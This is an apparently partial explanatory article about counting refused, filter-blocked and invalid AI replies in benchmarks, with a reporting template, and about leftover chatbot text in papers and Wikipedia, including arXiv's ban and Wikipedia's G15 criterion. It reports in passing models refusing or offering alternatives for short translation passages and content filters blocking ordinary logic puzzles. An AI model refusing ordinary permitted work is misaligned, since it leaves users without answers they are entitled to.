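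Part of the rise also came from the method, because removing those passages took away many of Gemini's worst results, while most of the other models lost mainly ordinary ones. The removed passages were unrepresentative too, since models tended to offer alternatives when a passage was short and lacked context, and 68% of the refusals concerned text from social media. The new ranking is therefore a poor guide for an app that translates short posts.

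The contest could have avoided much of the problem with a better prompt. Briakou and colleagues found that the instruction "output the translation and nothing else" works quite well. The ranking is out of date, since all eight models are from 2024 or earlier.

### Why each kind of failure needs its own column

Some answers are missing for reasons unrelated to how the model formats its replies. The connection may fail, or the provider's content-filtering software may block a request or reply it classifies as unsafe. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, gave 25 models 600 logic puzzles hidden in collections of letters, receipts and other documents, and reported blocked puzzles, connection failures and invalid replies in separate columns.

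The main score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately a model recovered the hidden facts. A missing answer counts as zero. The last column of the table divides this score by the share of puzzles the model answered.

| Model | Blocked by filter | Connection failed | Answered | Invalid, among answered | Score on all 600 | Score on answered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 50 | 550 | 0 | 0.906 | 0.99 |
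| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 0 | 445 | 16 | 0.669 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 443 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0 | 424 | 35 | 0.573 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.96 or more |

Claude Fable 5.1, the extreme case, came last of the 25 models, but it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on each of the 14 puzzles that reached it. If it had answered the other 586, its overall score could have been anything from 0.023 to almost 1. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of its ability to solve these puzzles, though it does show that a customer who sent them would almost always have received nothing. Eisner treats the scores of heavily blocked models as lower bounds.

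Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 answered almost the same number of puzzles, so a single column for missing answers would make them look alike. Kimi's missing answers were all connection failures, which a second run might fix. A filter that blocked puzzles for Sonnet would probably block them again, so its users would face the same gaps.

Excluding missing answers can inflate a model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. GPT-6 Sol answered all 600 puzzles and had the best score on the full set, 0.966. Astra answered only 550 because of connection failures. If Eisner had excluded the missing answers, Astra would have overtaken Sol with 0.99, but the failures were concentrated among the hardest puzzles, so Astra's score would have come from an easier set. The fair solution is to rerun the 50 missing puzzles.

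The filters also blocked some versions of the puzzles more often than others. Claude Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 puzzles in formal notation but only 56 of the other 480, so the model's score on answered puzzles comes entirely from one style of question.

The "invalid" column is the closest to output-format failures. Eisner counts invalid replies as answered, so Claude Opus 5 has 389 valid replies rather than 424. Non-overlapping columns that add up to the total would be easier to use.

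Eisner also tested the grading with a simple program that copies the puzzle back as its answer. Any score other than zero would have meant the grading was broken. The program scored zero, which confirms that echoing the prompt earns no credit in this test.

### Accounting for every exclusion

Some studies exclude replies without saying how many. In *OutSafe-Bench*, for example, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) removed empty and corrupted outputs before scoring nine models for safety. Their example is a connection error that their program had saved as if the model had written it. Without a count, readers can't tell whether such failures were common or affected one model more than the others. The researchers handled refusals better, keeping them under their own label for separate analysis.

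*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) demonstrates a sound way to measure how often models give valid answers. Ansari studied how evenly open models choose when asked for a random whole number, and calculated the choices directly from the models' probabilities instead of collecting replies. The same method gave the probability that a model would write a number in the right range and then stop, which is a validity rate without sampling error.

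Before the analysis, Ansari set two minimum validity rates, 0.01% for using a result at all and 10% for including it in the main comparisons. The lower limit removed 1,247 of 12,325 results (10.1%). According to an appendix, some of these came from a small Qwen model whose most likely first word was "Sure", so at temperature 0 it would never have begun with a number. Others came from Gemma models that returned no valid probabilities on one of the two computers, and Ansari acknowledges not finding the cause.

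The higher limit changed a main result. Without it, the base version of Mistral 7B would have appeared to choose more evenly than any other model, based on only 2.7% of its output. Parikh's unparsed CSV replies similarly made Granite look original. With the limit, the most even model was the base version of OLMo 2 7B, which gave a valid number 99.5% of the time.

A limit set beforehand can still be too lenient. Ansari's main comparisons include a Qwen model that gave a valid number only 11% of the time in one test.

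Another safeguard is to calculate the results with and without the exclusions. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) needed this in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* because their experiment itself caused failures. In two models, they switched off features that seemed to be involved in storytelling, and graders then rated how story-like the models' texts were. The change also raised the share of broken texts, which were nearly empty or full of repetition, from 2.1% to 12.7% in Gemma 2 2B and from 8.1% to 14.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Broken texts make poor stories, so they could have caused the whole drop in the ratings.

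Liu and colleagues kept the broken texts in their main results and reported how common they were in each condition. They then repeated the comparison without any prompt that had led to a broken text before or after the change. The original drops ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, and excluding these prompts changed none of them by more than 0.11. The conclusion also held under stricter and looser definitions of repetition. Under the strictest definition, however, only 137 of the 900 prompts for Gemma produced acceptable texts in every condition compared.

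Liu and colleagues gave the lowest rating to 22 texts that the graders couldn't score. All but one came from versions of Gemma with features switched off. Even if those 21 had all belonged to one set of 900 texts, giving them the highest rating instead would have changed that set's average by less than 0.1 points. Any study that assigns a score to missing answers can include a calculation like this.

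### A reporting template

The template below uses invented figures for model B on a test with 1,000 items. Each reply belongs in only one row, so that the numbers add up. For example, a reply with both a preamble and a placeholder counts as placeholder text, because trimming the preamble would still leave the placeholder.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules | Set before scoring and identical for all models |
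| Items in the test | 1,000 |
| Provider errors | 18, all cured by a second run, so 0 remain |
| Refusals and filter blocks | 12 |
| Cut-off replies | 20 |
| Prompt echoes | 30 |
| Label-only outputs | 40 |
| Placeholder text | 18 |
| Preambles and closing offers | 80 |
| Valid replies as received | 800 (validity rate 80%) |
| Score with all other replies counted as wrong | 0.72 |
| Score on valid replies only | 0.90 |
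| Possible range for all 1,000 items | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Repair | Trimmed 80 replies, of which 70 were right; score 0.79 on all items |
| Retries after a format failure | None; otherwise give the validity rate for the first and last attempts |
| Exclusions | None from the main score; otherwise list the number and reason for each model |
| Raw replies | Saved before repair and available with the results |

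## Checking for leftover chatbot text before publication

The shop's program can check every reply before it reaches a product page. A researcher who copies a paragraph from a chat window into a paper usually has no such program, and may copy the preamble or closing offer too. Someone then has to notice it when proofreading before publication. Both arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and Wikipedia now act against people who skip that step.

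### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for papers containing "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". 404 Media reported that arXiv bans the authors for one year and then accepts their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

Dietterich's examples of such evidence are invented references and remarks left by the model. One remark combines a preamble with a closing offer: "here is a 200 word summary; would you like me to make any changes?" In another, the model explains that the data in a table is illustrative and tells the author to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". An editor can delete the first remark and keep the summary. The second is far more serious because deleting it would leave a table of made-up results,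 which are a kind of placeholder text without brackets.

arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. A section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. CERN Courier (2026) describes the ban as a way to enforce existing standards rather than a new rule. arXiv's policy already made authors responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it.

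The second part of the penalty may be milder than Dietterich's announcement suggested. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and that arXiv will require peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases". It typically lifts that requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would let the collaboration identify and discipline the person who submitted the paper, though it might also suspend that person itself.

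### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed the aim but doubted that the ban would work. A study co-written by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. The study's estimates imply thousands of offending papers on arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. Richardson argued that if they pursued only a few, the risk of punishment would be too low to change anyone's behaviour.

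Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, defended the ban in the same article. She said that publishing has many rules but few ways to enforce them, and that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell authorship. The Next Web argues that the ban is also practical because arXiv doesn't have to decide whether a well-edited paper sounds machine-written, which current detection tools cannot do reliably.

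Richardson's objection is strongest for invented references, because a moderator has to search for each work and rule out an ordinary citation error. A leftover remark takes much less work to handle, because a simple text search can find it and a moderator can confirm it by reading one sentence, although an appeal would still take time.

But authors can find and delete the remark just as easily. A paper mill can too, and if arXiv bans one customer, the mill can sell its next paper to another. So this part of the rule is enforceable, but it will probably catch fewer people as more of them learn about it.

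### Wikipedia's criterion for quick deletion

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. Administrators can skip the discussion in clear-cut cases such as vandalism. In August 2025, the English-language Wikipedia extended this *speedy deletion* to articles that are plainly the unreviewed work of a language model, under a criterion now called G15. Editors wanted to be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people could generate them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

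Volunteer editors also maintain Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide to recognising such text that is advice rather than policy. In November 2025, the guide listed only three signs as covered by G15, describing them as the "most objective and least contestable". The first was communication intended for the user, and the other two concerned citations. By October 2026 the editors had expanded the guide considerably, but G15 was still limited to the most objective signs. None of the others is enough for speedy deletion on its own.

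The guide's phrases to watch for include "I hope this helps", "Certainly!" and "Would you like...". It also includes longer remarks from real edits. In March 2025, someone added a passage to the article on Foshan, a city in China, with advice to the user to present the content in a neutral tone. A draft from April 2026 contained the instruction "Delete this section before submission." Another draft, from May 2026, had advice in hidden comments, which are visible only to someone editing the page.

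The guide lists unfilled placeholders under the same heading, but warns that people can leave them too, since Wikipedia has its own fill-in-the-blank templates for new articles and someone may forget to complete one. An ordinary program that inserts names into fixed sentences can also leave a gap if a field is empty. A placeholder is therefore weaker evidence than "I hope this helps" that a language model wrote the text, but equally good evidence that nobody checked it.

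### Why remarks count for more than style

Style is weaker evidence because it has many innocent explanations. Language models learned to write from human text, including Wikipedia, and people are now picking up habits from the models. Even curly quotation marks, which ChatGPT typically uses, may only mean the author wrote in Microsoft Word.

People also misjudge style. The guide cites a 2025 preprint in which expert readers correctly identified 90% of machine-written texts but also wrongly flagged 3.3% of human-written ones. If one new article in ten were machine-written, about a quarter of the articles these readers flagged would be human-written. Readers with little experience of language models did only slightly better than chance. Detection software also makes errors, and a high score is not valid grounds for deletion under G15.

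An offer to give the reader a more detailed breakdown almost never belongs in an encyclopedia article. The main exception is a quotation from a chatbot, which an editor can recognise from the context. According to heise online, such an offer counts under the criterion as a sign that the submitter did not even proofread the text.

### Leftover text in journals

Alex Glynn, a librarian at the University of Louisville, maintains Academ-AI, the best-known collection of published cases. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analyses the first 500 cases, which comprise 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. Glynn found most of them by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "as an AI language model", then read each match and excluded those where the context explained the phrase.

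The table shows how common each sign was. One document can contain several.

| Sign | Share of the 500 documents |
|---|---|
| "I" or "my", referring to the chatbot | 55.2% |
| A reference to the model's last update or the end of its training data | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here" | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult newer or more authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| "You", addressed to the chatbot's user | 13.8% |
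| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| A statement that the writer is a language model | 8.6% |
| A statement that the writer lacks access to some data | 8.6% |

"Regenerate response" was the label on a button in early versions of ChatGPT, and 58 sets of authors seem to have copied it along with the reply. Because the model didn't write the phrase, improving its output could not have prevented the mistake.

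Major academic publishers missed these signs too. They published 20.8% of the documents, and almost all of those publishers require authors to declare their use of AI. One paper on lithium batteries, which the journal eventually retracted, opened its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic".

Journals corrected or retracted only 15 of the 500 documents (3.0%), five of them without a formal notice. Of the five articles that journals formally corrected but did not retract, only one then complied with the publisher's rules on declaring AI use. In another case, the journal published an erratum but left "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023" in the article.

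The cases in the collection are suspected, and some are less certain than others. About 34 documents carry publication dates before 2022, well before ChatGPT's release. Glynn kept them unless a reputable index confirmed the date, because dishonest publishers can falsify dates. This is reasonable, but some of the phrases in these documents may not have come from a chatbot.

### What leftover text proves

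A leftover remark shows that nobody properly checked that passage after pasting it, but not how much of the remaining text came from a model. Two of Glynn's cases contain the words "Regenerate response" but otherwise have little in common.

The first was a medical paper in the journal *Toxins*. The authors explained in a published correction that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some newly added text and had forgotten to remove the label. If that account is right, they wrote the research themselves and were careless with one late change. The second was a *PLOS ONE* paper on teaching methods, with the label in its reference list. The editors then checked all 76 references and found that 18 apparently did not exist. The authors said they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant.

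Dietterich's conclusion that "we can't trust anything in the paper" is therefore too strong as a claim about the paper's contents, since the findings in the first case may be sound. It makes more sense as a way to decide how arXiv's volunteers spend their time. Once authors have shown that they didn't check one passage, the volunteers have little reason to check the rest for them.

Leftover chatbot text is also weak evidence of forbidden AI use. Since March 2026, the English-language Wikipedia has banned editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, but it still allows them to use one to copyedit their own writing. A remark such as "Certainly, here is the corrected paragraph" could come from permitted copyediting.

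A paper with no leftover chatbot text may still be machine-written, because someone can remove that text in a few minutes of proofreading without checking any facts. Glynn suspects that lightly edited machine text, just as flawed as the obvious cases, is already common in journals. Physics World (2026) reports an analysis of more than 5.2 million papers, which found that AI use has risen sharply and that far more researchers use AI than admit it.

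### Why published cases don't give a failure rate

A count of published cases can't show how often models fail either. A case enters Glynn's collection only if a model writes a telltale phrase, the author leaves it in, the reviewers and editors miss it, and someone later searches for it. Very different failure rates can produce the same count:

| | Careful authors | Careless authors |
|---|---|---|
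| Replies pasted into papers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with a preamble | 10% | 1% |
| Share of those preambles left in | 0.5% | 50% |
| Published cases | 500 | 500 |

These figures are invented and rest on the optimistic assumption that someone finds every case. Models add preambles ten times as often in the first column, but the number of published cases is the same.

Many of these remarks were probably acceptable in the chat and became faults only when a researcher pasted them into a paper. Measuring how often models fail requires the prompts and raw replies, as in the studies of one-word answers and JSON.

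### A short check for an editor

An editor can look for leftover text in a few minutes. The steps below also work for the shop's product pages.

1. Read the first and last sentences of the whole text and of every section, abstract and caption. People often paste chatbot replies one section at a time, so a closing offer may be in the middle of the document. Look for anything addressed to the author instead of the reader.
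2. Search for square and curly brackets. Each pair should have a purpose, such as a citation, an editor's note or a formula. Also open any comments or hidden text in the file.
3. Read through the headings and check that each has text under it. A heading followed directly by a subheading may be normal house style, but a heading with nothing beneath it means that something is missing.
4. Search the tables, figures and captions for words such as "illustrative", "sample data", "fill in" and "real numbers". If a note describes the data as illustrative, ask the author for the original data before accepting the table.

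Before deleting leftover text, an editor should save a copy, ask the author how the text got there, and check the facts and numbers in that passage. Wikipedia's guide warns that removing the visible signs can hide more serious problems. The editor should also look up every reference in the document, as the editors of *PLOS ONE* did.
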